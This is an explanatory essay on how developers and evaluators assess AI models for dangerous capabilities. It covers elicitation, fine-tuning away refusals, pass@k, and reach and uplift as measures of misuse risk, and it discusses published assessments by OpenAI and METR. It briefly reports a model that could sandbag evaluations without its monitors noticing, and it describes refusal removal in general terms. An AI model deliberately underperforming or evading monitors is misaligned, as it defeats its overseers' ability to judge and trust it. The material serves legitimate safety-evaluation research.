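# Does dangerous capability assessment need to separate latent from taught abilities?

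## What a dangerous capability test measures, and what "latent" and "taught" mean

A dangerous capability assessment combines a test of whether an AI model could help cause severe harm with a judgment about whether to release the model and with what safeguards. Companies that build large language models run these assessments before release, most often on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and how much a model can do without a human directing it. In 2025, several developers released new models with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey written with guidance from experts in more than 30 countries.

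Testers often give a model extra training before they test it, because it may not otherwise show everything it can do. If it then passes, the training may have brought out an ability the model already had or taught it a new one. People who work on these assessments disagree about whether they need to know which happened.

### From a threat to a decision

An assessment starts from a threat model, which is a stated account of who might cause harm, by what route and with what resources. One threat model might describe a lone hobbyist trying to grow a known pathogen, and another might describe a state agency with its own laboratories and computing cluster. The same AI system may make a large difference to the hobbyist and almost none to the agency.

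The assessor derives a capability threshold from the threat model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, defines the threshold as the point at which a model would make someone markedly more able to do severe harm than existing tools would. A model that only repeats what any library holds therefore does not cross the threshold, however alarming its answers look.

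Nobody can ethically check whether an amateur with a chatbot can build a weapon, so assessors use proxy tasks. Some are multiple-choice questions on laboratory procedure, or open questions that experts grade. In others, the model works as an agent, carrying out a multi-step job on a computer by itself. The most expensive kind is the uplift trial, in which people attempt a difficult task with the model's help and the assessor measures how far they get. All of these scores are only indirect evidence of the harm a model could enable. Shah and colleagues concede that turning a threshold such as "meaningfully increases" an amateur's ability into a pass mark takes an enormous amount of threat modelling. Developers also tend to set the mark somewhat below the real threshold, to have time to prepare safeguards before a model reaches it.

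A developer can use a low score to argue that the model lacks the ability and needs no special protection. If the score is high, the developer can't make that argument and has to either show that its safeguards are good enough or withhold the model.

*Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's account of assessing a model shortly before release, shows the whole sequence. OpenAI considered two ways Astra could cause harm. Malicious people could use it to attack well-defended systems, or it could take unauthorised actions itself. A model meets the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. It also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

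Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of tasks in which a model builds attacks from known flaws. OpenAI did not rely on this score because Astra may have seen the answers during training, a problem known as contamination. Its engineers assembled 20 more recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it found ways past the defenses of both. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold. It delayed parts of the model's development and release, strengthened refusals and monitoring, and at first limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers.

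### Why a raw score can be too low

OpenAI's published benchmark results are for Astra with the wider access meant for defenders, not the version ordinary users get. Assessors have good reason to test that way because of how developers train models.

The first and longest stage of training uses a vast body of text to set the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Fine-tuning then trains the resulting model further on a smaller body of data or tasks. In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies examples of good answers and the model learns to imitate them. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, a person or program scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, so the trainer needs a way to recognise a good answer but doesn't have to supply one.

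Developers use both methods for refusal training, which makes a model decline harmful requests without removing the ability to fulfil them. They show the model examples of polite refusals, or give it pairs of answers, one harmless and one harmful, and reward the harmless one. Shah and colleagues cite evidence that the effect is shallow because most of it comes from changing the first few tokens (words or pieces of words) of the response.

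A model that refuses a test question scores zero on it, even if it could have answered. Developers therefore also test "helpful-only" versions, which lack the safeguards. In July 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested both versions of Claude Opus 5 to see whether it could run a harmful influence campaign by itself. The fully trained version refused, so Anthropic could learn about the ability only from the helpful-only version, which fell well short.

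Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two products that use the same weights. Fable, for the general public, has safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos, for vetted users, relaxes them. Anthropic judged that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Fable's safeguards block a member of the public who tries such a task, but the underlying model is as capable of it in Fable as in Mythos.

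Refusals are the easiest cause of a low score to notice, but often the cause is a vague prompt, a missing tool, or test software that cuts off the end of the instructions. Shah and colleagues mention one team that raised a model's score on a cybersecurity benchmark by as much as twentyfold, using methods such as giving it tools and letting it reason step by step before it answered.

Elicitation is any effort, whether by prompting, tools or fine-tuning, to get a model's best performance on a task. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the government, lists the common techniques that need no retraining in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. A tester can prompt the model to break a task into parts, connect it to a command line or the internet, or have several copies criticise one another's work. A tester can also build a scaffold, which is software that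 leads the model through rounds of trying and revising. According to AISI, research has found that elicitation improves performance about as much as using five to twenty times as much computing power in training. An assessor who skips elicitation can therefore greatly underestimate a model's dangerous capabilities.

The techniques a person can use depend on their access to the model's weights. Outsiders can use a closed model only through the developer's services, and can fine-tune it only if the developer offers that option. Anyone can download an open-weight model and retrain it, so refusal training offers little protection against a person with modest technical skill.

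A more troubling reason for a low score is sandbagging, when a model deliberately underperforms on a test. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that, in experiments that pushed the model to evade the company's monitors, it could underperform in evaluations without the monitors detecting it.

### Many attempts

Another way to get more out of a model is simply to ask again. Models usually produce their answers with some randomness, so a model that fails once may succeed on the next try. The usual measure of this is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

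pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.01 and k = 100, this comes to about 63%. A model that fails 99 times in 100 looks harmless in a test that allows one attempt per task, but someone who can make 100 attempts will more likely than not succeed at least once.

The formula applies to one task at a time, so using it on an average over many tasks can mislead. Suppose a model always solves one task in a hundred and never solves the other 99. Its average success rate is also 1%, but it stays at 1% even with a hundred attempts at each task. Repeated attempts also help only if the person making them can recognise a success. A working software exploit is obvious as soon as it runs, but a correct laboratory protocol may look just like 99 subtly wrong ones until somebody tries them in the lab.

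### Latent and taught abilities

Fine-tuning can teach a model new abilities as well as reveal abilities it already has. This undermines the assumption, made so far, that a higher score is a more accurate one.

A latent capability is an ability that the model does not show by default but will show after little added information. A taught capability depends on substantial new information from later training. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same distinction between fine-tuning that "elicits" structure already present in the model and fine-tuning that "teaches" structure the model lacked. The paper also points out that an ordinary test before fine-tuning cannot distinguish the two cases, because a model can score zero whether the ability is latent or absent.

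As a harmless example, suppose a developer trains a model on a large body of chemistry texts, then overcautiously trains it to refuse any question that involves a reagent. The model refuses even to explain how to measure the acidity of vinegar. Someone then fine-tunes it on thirty questions about acids, with plain answers, and it begins to answer questions about polymers and batteries correctly too. None of the thirty examples covered those topics, so the model's knowledge of them cannot have come from the fine-tuning and must have been latent.

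Now suppose a model has never seen a word of some language with no close relatives, and is then trained on a textbook of that language. Before the training it could translate nothing, and afterwards it can translate simple sentences. If the training is repeated from the start without the textbook's chapter on the past tense, the model won't learn the past tense. The model was already generally good with grammar, but the words and endings came from the book, so the ability to translate was taught.

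*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar distinction for prompts. A model "exhibits" an ability if it performs well on a representative set of inputs. It "possesses" the ability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so, meaning a prompt that does not itself supply the ability. For translating French words, an instruction to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but a prompt that includes a French–English dictionary is not. "Possesses" is narrower than Donoway and colleagues' "latent" because it excludes abilities that a little fine-tuning would bring out but no prompt would.

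Many cases fall between the chemistry library and the unknown language. Imagine a model trained on a great deal of Portuguese and Spanish but, by an accident of data filtering, no Galician, which is closely related to both. Its owner fine-tunes it on a forty-page Galician primer. The model can now translate newspaper articles, including hundreds of words that the primer never lists, because it can infer them from Portuguese. It needed the primer to get the spelling and verb endings right, but forty pages would have taught it only basic phrases without its earlier training on Portuguese. The resulting ability is mostly latent but partly taught, so neither label fully describes it.

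Reinforcement learning produces cases that are just as hard to classify. A model might solve a certain kind of puzzle once in a hundred tries, then solve most of them after long training on scores alone. The trainer never showed it a solution, which suggests that the ability was latent. But thousands of scores also carry information, and the model may have built later skills on earlier ones. Even removing refusals is less clear-cut than the chemistry example suggests. Greenblatt and colleagues observe that when fine-tuning undoes a model's safety training, it is not always clear whether the fine-tuning elicits a hidden ability or restores a lost one.

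The problem is that the words "little" and "substantial" mark only the two ends of a scale. Donoway and colleagues want to replace them with a measurement in bits.

### The dispute

On one view, a judgment of risk should ignore the distinction and consider only reach, which is roughly the best performance a given actor can get from a model with given money, data, skill, time and access. If a small group can turn a model into a competent guide to making a weapon, the danger is the same whether fine-tuning uncovered the knowledge or supplied it. Those who want to keep the distinction mostly want it for other tasks, such as forecasting, detecting sandbagging and assigning responsibility. For forecasting, *The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 paper that compares elicitation techniques, notes that people have drawn latent capabilities out of models long after release, and Donoway and colleagues expect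 a taught ability to face a higher and more predictable barrier than a latent one. For sandbagging, an assessor who sees a score jump after fine-tuning would like to know whether the model had been holding back or has just learned something. Fine-tuning may also fail to bring out an ability, a possibility that Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* takes seriously even for models that do not actively resist the training. As for responsibility, when one company releases a model and another fine-tunes it into something dangerous, it seems, at least at first sight, to matter which company gave the model the dangerous ability.

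## The case for judging only what an actor can reach

To argue that only reach matters, one first has to say exactly what it is. Take one proxy task and one model, M. A modification is anything a person might do to raise the model's score on that task, such as rewriting the prompt, connecting tools, making a hundred attempts or fine-tuning the weights. Every modification costs something. The reach of M at budget b is the highest score obtainable by any modification that costs at most b:

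R(M, b) = the maximum score of m(M), over all modifications m with cost(m) ≤ b.

The budget b covers money, computing power, data, skill, time and access, because a shortage of any of them can make a modification impossible. For example, someone with $1 million who can use the model only through a chat window can't fine-tune its weights. Reach never falls as the budget grows, because someone with more of everything can do anything that someone with less can do.

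### The argument

The reach-only view applies this definition to misuse, in which a person sets out to do harm with a model's help. It rests on four premises:

1. In misuse, a model adds to the harm only through what some person can get it to do.
2. What a person with budget b can get from model M on a given task is R(M, b).
3. Two models that give every would-be attacker the same means of doing harm pose the same misuse risk.
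4. Two models can have the same reach at every attacker's budget even though one already has the ability and the other would have to learn it.

Two such models therefore pose the same misuse risk, whatever their history. An assessor who knows what an actor can reach with a model learns nothing more about that risk by finding out whether the ability was latent or taught.

Premise 3 is close to a definition of misuse risk, and few people would reject it. Premise 2 is easier to dispute, because R(M, b) is a maximum and an attacker may never find the modification that achieves it. Almost any fine-tuning might bring out the ability in one model, while only a single unusual recipe might do so in another. The best $200 modification might give both models the same score, but an attacker without expert advice would do much better with the first.

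A defender of the view can reply that b should include the work of finding the recipe, such as weeks of failed experiments. The two models then no longer have the same reach. This reply preserves the premise but makes reach harder to measure. A tester who finds the recipe in the first week will underestimate how much work most attackers would need, and a tester who never finds it will report a reach that is too low.

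### Two invented models

In this example with invented numbers, an assessor tests two models with public weights, L and T, on the same dangerous task. Both score 5% as released. Model L rises to 60% after $200 of fine-tuning and to only 62% after $1 million. Model T rises to 12% after $200 and reaches 60% only after $50,000. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example assumes neither score changes between these points.

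| Budget | Reach of model L | Reach of model T |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 5% | 5% |
| $200 | 60% | 12% |
| $1,000 | 60% | 12% |
| $50,000 | 60% | 60% |
| $1 million | 62% | 60% |

Suppose also that the danger threshold in the assessor's threat model is 50%. For an actor with $1,000, model L is well above the threshold and model T is far below it. An actor with $1 million gets 62% from one and 60% from the other, both above the threshold. An assessor who worries mainly about lone hobbyists should treat the two releases very differently, while one who worries only about well-funded groups should treat them alike.

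L stands for "latent" and T for "taught", and most people who saw these curves would guess which was which. But the assessor reached both judgments from the table alone.

The guess could also be wrong. Suppose most of the $50,000 for model T pays for collecting and cleaning data that the model never saw in its original training. If somebody then posts the finished dataset online, the cost of reaching 60% drops to $200. The ability is still taught, since the model still has to take in all that information, but a hobbyist can now get as much from model T as from model L. An assessor who had assumed that model T's ability was expensive to reach because it was taught would miss the change.

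Shah and colleagues use cost in much the same way when they discuss unlearning, which means removing a dangerous ability from a model. Ideally, they say, restoring the ability should cost about as much as creating it in a model that never had it, so that the two models have the same reach curve. They add that a method that only raises the cost of restoration still reduces risk, particularly if the developer keeps the weights private.

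### What the model can do and what a user can do with it

Judging only what an actor can reach may seem to leave out what the model itself is able to do. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". The quotation marks are theirs, and they don't assume that a model has intentions. A model counts as trying to add two numbers if addition is the best explanation of its output.

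One proposed way to test whether a model is really adding is to alter the question. If it is adding 23 and 34, its answer should change when 24 replaces 23, but not when the word "plus" replaces the sign. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model gives the right answer but would fail the test, because it would still answer 57 if 24 replaced 23. Its right answer is therefore no evidence that it can add.

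On this account, refusal training usually just makes a model try less often. Fine-tuning is harder to handle because Harding and Sharadin identify a model by its architecture and weights. A fine-tuned model is therefore strictly a different model, and its success is only indirect evidence about the original. They think this evidence counts when the fine-tuning takes very little computing power compared with the original training. They also suggest the computing power needed as a natural measure of how hard a capability is to elicit. Computing power is one component of b, so even an account of what the model itself can do ends up using something like a reach curve.

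All of this concerns claims of the form "the model is able to do X". Harding and Sharadin distinguish these from claims of the form "a user is able to do X, using the model", which they leave to another paper. They point out that inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware with a model's help even if the model cannot create malware itself.

The reach-only view judges a model by what its users can do with it. A model that repeats a working exploit from its training data hasn't shown that it can write exploits, but anyone who runs the exploit still gets into the target system. Conversely, if a perfect filter blocked every harmful output, the model would keep its harmful ability but its users couldn't use it.

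This shows that the definition of R(M, b) is loose, because it scores only the model's output. A correct laboratory protocol is of little use to someone who can't hold a pipette steady. Strictly, the assessor should score the person and the model together, as uplift trials do, and treat the model's own score as a cheaper substitute.

### How much effort to match

Google DeepMind's stated approach to elicitation is close to the reach-only view. Shah and colleagues say the score that matters is the one a model can achieve with about as much enhancement as a motivated bad actor would carry out. One reason they give is that someone may discover a better technique after release, which would show that the developer had released the model with too little protection.

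Shah and colleagues admit, however, that there is no clear point at which elicitation is enough, because there is always another way to improve the score. A cautious developer could put in more effort than any attacker would. They think this is probably too conservative and a poor use of effort that could go to other safety work, but they leave open how much elicitation is right.

The model alone can't settle that question because R(M, b) has no value until somebody chooses b, which describes the attacker. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) makes a similar point about test results in general, which depend on the elicitation procedure, scoring rule, threat model and sampling protocol as well as on the model.

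In practice, developers seldom state b precisely. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, collected descriptions of attackers from the published safety policies of twelve AI companies. The most specific came from Magic, a small American developer, which describes a talented computer science undergraduate who works for three months and spends $1 million on computing power. Other companies refer to "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without defining either term, and some describe no actor at all. An assessor can't decide from those terms alone whether to allow a model five attempts at a task or a hundred. Zhang also found that such descriptions are largely missing from major developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, whose models outsiders can modify most freely.

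Under Microsoft's policy, the resources for elicitation should be extrapolated to those available to the actors in each threat model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives this part of the policy 75%, crediting it for linking elicitation to attackers' resources. The policy loses marks because Microsoft doesn't say what resources it assumes attackers have, or how much computing power it would use for fine-tuning.

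### Uncertain budgets

Even a careful assessor can only guess at attackers' budgets. One remedy is to replace the single budget with a distribution, as Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, do for novices, meaning people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. They measure effort in time. Experts on the threat estimate p(t), the probability that an attempt succeeds after time t, and a density f(t) for how long novices are willing to keep trying. If a is the expected number of attempts per year and D the expected damage from each success, then

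annual risk = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

The developer calculates this for a world without the AI assistant and again for a world with it, and the difference is the risk that the assistant adds. Safeguards lower that risk by stretching p(t) along the time axis, because a user who spends a week getting past them needs a week longer to have the same chance of success. The formula does not include how the assistant acquired its abilities.

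A distribution over budgets also shows when uncertainty about them matters. If 95 of every 100 would-be attackers have $1,000 and the other five have $1 million (again, invented numbers), the average attacker's reach is about 60% with model L and 14% with model T. If the proportions are reversed, the averages are about 62% and 58%. A bad guess about attackers' budgets therefore barely affects the assessment of model L but affects that of model T a lot. The assessor needs good information about budgets only where the reach curve is steep, which for model T is between $1,000 and $50,000.

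Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and say that some of its assumptions are false but can be made conservative. The model assumes a fixed number of attempts per year, but a very useful assistant would probably attract more attempts and might let each attacker take on more victims. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) separately estimates increases in the chance that an attack succeeds, the number of attacks, and the ability to go after bigger and better-defended targets. A success rate on one task measures only the chance of success, so an assessor who wants to use what an actor can reach as a proxy for harm needs several scores, including some that measure how much an attacker can do in a week.

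The harder difficulty is that budgets have several dimensions. Zhang describes an attacker by technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Infrastructure has four levels and the others have five each, which makes 12,500 possible profiles. Many of these can't be ranked against each other. A small extremist cell might have little money and no laboratory but years to work and a member with a relevant degree, while a criminal group might have plenty of money and nobody who understands biology. The cell may get more from one model and the criminal group more from another, in which case neither model has the greater reach overall.

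So the reach curve is a surface in many dimensions, and no developer can measure more than a few points on it. This is a serious practical limit, but it is no reason to judge present misuse risk by the latent–taught distinction, because an assessor who knows only that an ability is latent has even less idea which of the 12,500 attackers could use it.

### When the attacker supplies the dangerous part

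The most interesting objection concerns the content of the fine-tuning data. Suppose an attacker brings model T up to 60% by training it on a detailed account of the dangerous procedure. Anyone who can write such an account already has much of the dangerous knowledge. In the extreme case, a model memorizes a recipe and recites it to the person who wrote it. The model contributes nothing, yet it scores perfectly, and R(M, b) is as high as if it had worked out the recipe itself. The origin of the ability therefore does seem to matter, because the model adds less when the attacker has to teach it more.

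The reply is to subtract what the attacker could have done anyway. Counterfactual uplift is reach with the model minus reach without it:

U(M, b) = R(M, b) − R(none, b),

where R(none, b) is the best score the same actor could get by spending the same budget on anything else, such as textbooks, a search engine or hired help. The actor's own knowledge counts in both terms, so it cancels out. Zhang reasons in the same way that prior knowledge determines how much of the gap an AI system has to bridge.

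Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two groups each spend $50,000 on model T and each score 60%. The first group consists of trained specialists who wrote the fine-tuning data themselves and would have scored 58% without a model, so their uplift is 2 points. The second group bought the same data from a stranger and can barely follow it. They would have scored 15% by reading it on their own, so their uplift is 45 points. The model, the data and the amount of teaching are the same in both cases, so the fact that the ability was taught can't explain the difference in uplift.

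A latent ability can likewise give almost no uplift, if the model only knows what the attacker could find in a library. In practice, the latent–taught distinction and uplift will often lead to similar conclusions, since people who have to supply a lot of dangerous information tend to know a lot already. But when the conclusions differ, uplift is the better guide to misuse risk, because it measures how much the attacker gained rather than how much the model had to learn.

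Assessors can also measure uplift in trials with human participants. Zhang describes a trial from March 2026 by Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, in which novices answered questions on biosecurity tasks. Some could use several leading language models, and the rest had only ordinary internet search. The novices with the models were about four times as accurate. A trial like this estimates performance with and without the models, but only at one budget and for one kind of actor. To get an estimate for another budget or kind of actor, an assessor has to recruit more people.

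### Without the model, but with what else?

The term R(none, b) depends on what else the attacker is allowed to use. Under a "pre-AI" baseline, the attacker has only the tools that existed before modern AI systems (around 2023). Under a "post-AI" baseline, the attacker also has the most dangerous models already available. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they mean.

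The choice of baseline can reverse a verdict. Suppose the dataset that teaches model T would work equally well on a dozen other open-weight models. Model T then gives the untrained group a large uplift over a pre-AI baseline but almost none over a post-AI baseline, because the group could have fine-tuned one of the other models. OpenAI made a comparison of this sort in 2025, when it studied its own open-weight gpt-oss models and found that rival open models did about as well on biology questions.

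*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that, by October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with a published safety framework referred in some way to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's framework, for instance, allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, so long as the adjustment did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. This reasoning is sensible for a single decision, since strict safeguards on one model achieve little if an attacker can switch to another.

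Judging each new model only by its uplift over the best model already available can let large increases in risk build up over many releases. If a rule permits any release with an uplift below 5 points, ten successive releases of 4 points each would all pass, and attackers would end up 40 points better off. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" effect. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers the danger greatest for open-weight models, because nobody can withdraw them and each one becomes a permanent part of the next baseline. An assessor can avoid this problem by reporting uplift against both the best available model and a pre-AI baseline, or by keeping the pre-AI baseline fixed.

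### The human in the argument

Premise 1 assumes that the actor is human. So does the budget, which belongs to someone who chooses a modification and pays for it, and so does uplift, which compares what that person could do with and without the model. Shah and colleagues distinguish misuse, where the user is the adversary, from misalignment, where the AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, asks what a model can enable an actor "or, in some cases, itself" to accomplish. The argument from reach does not cover cases where the model itself is the actor. Subtracting a baseline fails there too. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts its calculations from the level of risk without language models, but notes that scenarios in which people lose control of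 an AI system have no such baseline.

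## Estimating reach in practice

To estimate one point on a model's reach curve, an assessor has to do roughly what an attacker would do. The assessor names the actor, fixes a budget, chooses training data and tools, trains the model, and tests it on tasks it has not practised. Finally, the assessor compares the score with what the same actor could get from other models. Much of the difficulty is in interpreting a failed task, because either the model or the tester may be at fault.

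### METR's rules for failed tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published guidelines for estimating reach in 2024, and much of later practice is based on them. The guidelines aim for a score that reflects what a model could do after a plausible amount of enhancement, without requiring the tester to do all of that enhancement. One reason to account for enhancement is that someone may steal the model or retrain it. Even if no one can, users of a popular model will try more prompts and tools than a tester can foresee. METR also worries that a developer could tweak a model to fail the particular tasks in a test while keeping most of the relevant ability.

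The tester first trains the model to follow instructions and use tools, and gives it the best scaffold available. The tester then uses two sets of tasks. On the development set, the tester can study each failure and try to fix it by any means. On the test set, which produces the reported score, the tester may correct only some kinds of failure. Without this split, the tester could tune the model to the test tasks, and the score would be too high.

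METR sorts failures into three classes:

| Class | Examples | Treatment in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The model refuses, or a bug cuts off its instructions | Fix the fault and rerun, patch it and carry on, or count the run as a success |
| Real | The model reasons wrongly about a hard technical concept, or lacks specialist knowledge | Try to cure it on the development set, then let any remaining failures stand |
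| Tradeoff | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or try to cure it on the development set and let the rest stand |

METR defines a spurious failure as one that is unrelated to the model's underlying capability. A little training or a bug fix removes it, and the same fix works on nearly all tasks. Leaving bugs aside, an ability masked by such a failure comes very close to meeting the definition of latent, so a tester who calls a failure spurious has already judged that the ability is latent.

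METR treats missing knowledge the same way. If a model fails because it doesn't know today's date or how its tools work, the failure is spurious, since a few sentences added to every prompt would fix it. The failure is real if the model lacks a fact that only one task requires, because providing that fact would give away part of the answer.

The importance of this judgment depends on how the tester treats refusals. Suppose a model refuses 30 of 100 questions and answers 40 of the other 70 correctly. If the tester gets the model to stop refusing and asks the 30 questions again, the rerun measures the score, which could be anywhere from 40 to 70. If the tester counts each refusal as a success, the score is 70, which assumes that the model knew every answer it declined to give. It may not have, since models also refuse questions they would have got wrong. A defender of the reach-only view can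 accept the rerun, which requires only that the fix take few resources. Counting refusals as successes replaces a measurement with a guess about latent ability, although in a safety test the guess errs on the side of caution.

METR also forbids testers from lowering the score through their choice of which runs to exclude. Testers must declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and ideally another team then tries to do so. METR calls the scheme a set of informed guesses. When it proposed the scheme, it had not yet run a full evaluation this way or tested whether the three classes of failure behave differently.

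### OpenAI's imagined attacker

OpenAI carried out the whole procedure in August 2025, before it released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. It retrained the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests, which is a poor guide to what people can do with a model after retraining it.

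The assumed adversary has expertise in machine learning, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialist data, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but cannot train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. This limit makes sense because a group that could build its own equivalent would gain little from the release.

OpenAI first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without hurting its general abilities. It then trained the model in biology and cybersecurity. The biology material included public and in-house question sets, exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, and web search practice. For cybersecurity, the model practised on 264 "capture-the-flag" challenges, competition puzzles in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to retrieve hidden text.

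The cybersecurity tests show how much care a held-out set needs. OpenAI trained on challenges from high-school and university competitions, used a separate public benchmark to decide when to stop, and kept the professional challenges for the final test. Since the model could browse the web, OpenAI also had to block the sites where people post solutions. For one biology test, PhD biologists wrote down protocols they had used in their own laboratories and that nobody could find online.

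OpenAI compared the results with those of its closed model o3, which it had judged to be below its "High" threshold. In biology, a model meets that threshold if it can give novices meaningful counterfactual help in creating known threats. OpenAI also compared the results with those of three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

In biology, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge but scored below it on OpenAI's other tests. On four tests from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, it roughly matched o3 and scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model with browsing. It was generally the most capable open-weight model, though on some tests its lead was small enough to be noise. Retraining made the largest difference on long-answer questions about biological threats. The released version scored zero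 because it refused them all, while the retrained version scored higher than human experts, who got about 20%. The retrained version was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in protocols.

In cybersecurity, the training raised the score on professional challenges only slightly, within the margin of error, and the score stayed below o3's. In five simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Most failures occurred because the model misjudged time limits, misused its tools, or gave up too soon on approaches that were working, problems that had little to do with hacking itself. OpenAI also tried training the model to imitate successful solutions and having it choose among several possible next steps, but neither added more than four percentage points.

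Wallace and colleagues then asked how far sheer repetition could take an attacker. Their formula generalises the one for independent attempts:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α),

where p is again the success rate of one attempt and α allows for attempts that tend to fail for the same reason. With α = 0.5, a hundred attempts are worth only ten independent ones. After fitting the formula to the measured scores, they estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach 75% on the professional set. A well-resourced group could afford that when it searches open-source code on its own machines, they think, but so many attempts would probably deter an intruder who needs to stay unseen on a live system.

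The figure is an extrapolation and may overstate what an attacker could achieve, because the formula assumes that enough attempts would solve every challenge. If more than a quarter of the challenges are beyond the model, no number of attempts will reach 75%.

### Where the biology gain came from

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the removal of refusals and to the browsing tool. This also explains why cybersecurity differed, since neither helped much there. The original model never refused the cybersecurity tests, and even after training with a browser, the model made no attempt to browse 74% of the time. Browsing turned up something helpful in only 4% of cases.

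The gain from removing refusals is a very clear case of latent ability. Browsing is harder to classify because the model gets the information from the web while it works, so the information was neither in the weights beforehand nor put there by the training. The specialist training may also have taught the model something, but in these results it accounts for the smaller part of the gain.

OpenAI also examined whether gpt-oss lacked biology knowledge. It had cut several biology datasets in the model's original training by about half, yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model trained without that cut. Wallace and colleagues suggest that an attacker might therefore gain little, at least quickly, by training gpt-oss on more biology texts. They are unsure, and elsewhere say that restoring the filtered documents might yield further gains.

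OpenAI didn't need this breakdown to decide on the release. If an adversary with more than $1 million can't push the model past the threshold, neither can anyone with less money, less skill and worse data. This holds whatever mix of latent and taught ability produced the model's score.

The breakdown would have mattered more if the score had been above the threshold. OpenAI would then have had to estimate how many other people could reach that score, which depends heavily on whether they need a browser and a cheap way to remove refusals or a million-dollar training run. Even so, OpenAI would have needed to know the cost of each ingredient. It already had part of this information because it also tested a version of gpt-oss with only the refusals removed, which gives a second score at a lower cost.

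The breakdown does affect confidence in the score. If specialist training adds little, the model may be near its limit, or the training may have been poor. For cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues favour the first explanation, because gpt-oss had already been trained extensively as a general agent. In the 2025 abstract of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, they say that the results contributed to the decision to release the model. In the abstract of the ICLR 2026 version, they say instead that the results led OpenAI to believe the net new harm was limited.

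### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR and other outsiders to criticise the method before the release, and METR published its review in October 2025. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, could propose only changes that OpenAI could make in 14 business days, and at first saw results only for o4-mini. It made 17 recommendations. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR counted eight.

One of the urgent recommendations was to report refusal rates before and after the training, and to specify which failures were refusals and which showed a lack of ability. An estimate of reach needs this distinction because an attacker could probably remove a refusal that survives the training with a little more work. Such a refusal is therefore a sign that the score is too low, while a wrong answer is not. So the assessor has to judge whether an ability is latent in order to check the estimate, even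 if the final judgment of risk does not use that information.

OpenAI responded with results for the version that had only its refusals removed. Outside testers can now sometimes separate latent from taught abilities themselves. For SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI supplied several variants of one underlying model, including one with no biological safeguards.

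METR also looked closely at ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find mistakes in protocols. It was the only one of the four biology tests in use at the time on which o3 had not beaten the experts, so a model's score seemed likely to strongly influence whether OpenAI would class the model as High. An early version of the test had overestimated performance. OpenAI corrected the test, reran all the models, and added training data that resembled the test more closely.

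METR's remaining complaint was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for the High threshold, such as which expert baselines a model would have to exceed. When METR raised the point again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them or the reasoning behind them.

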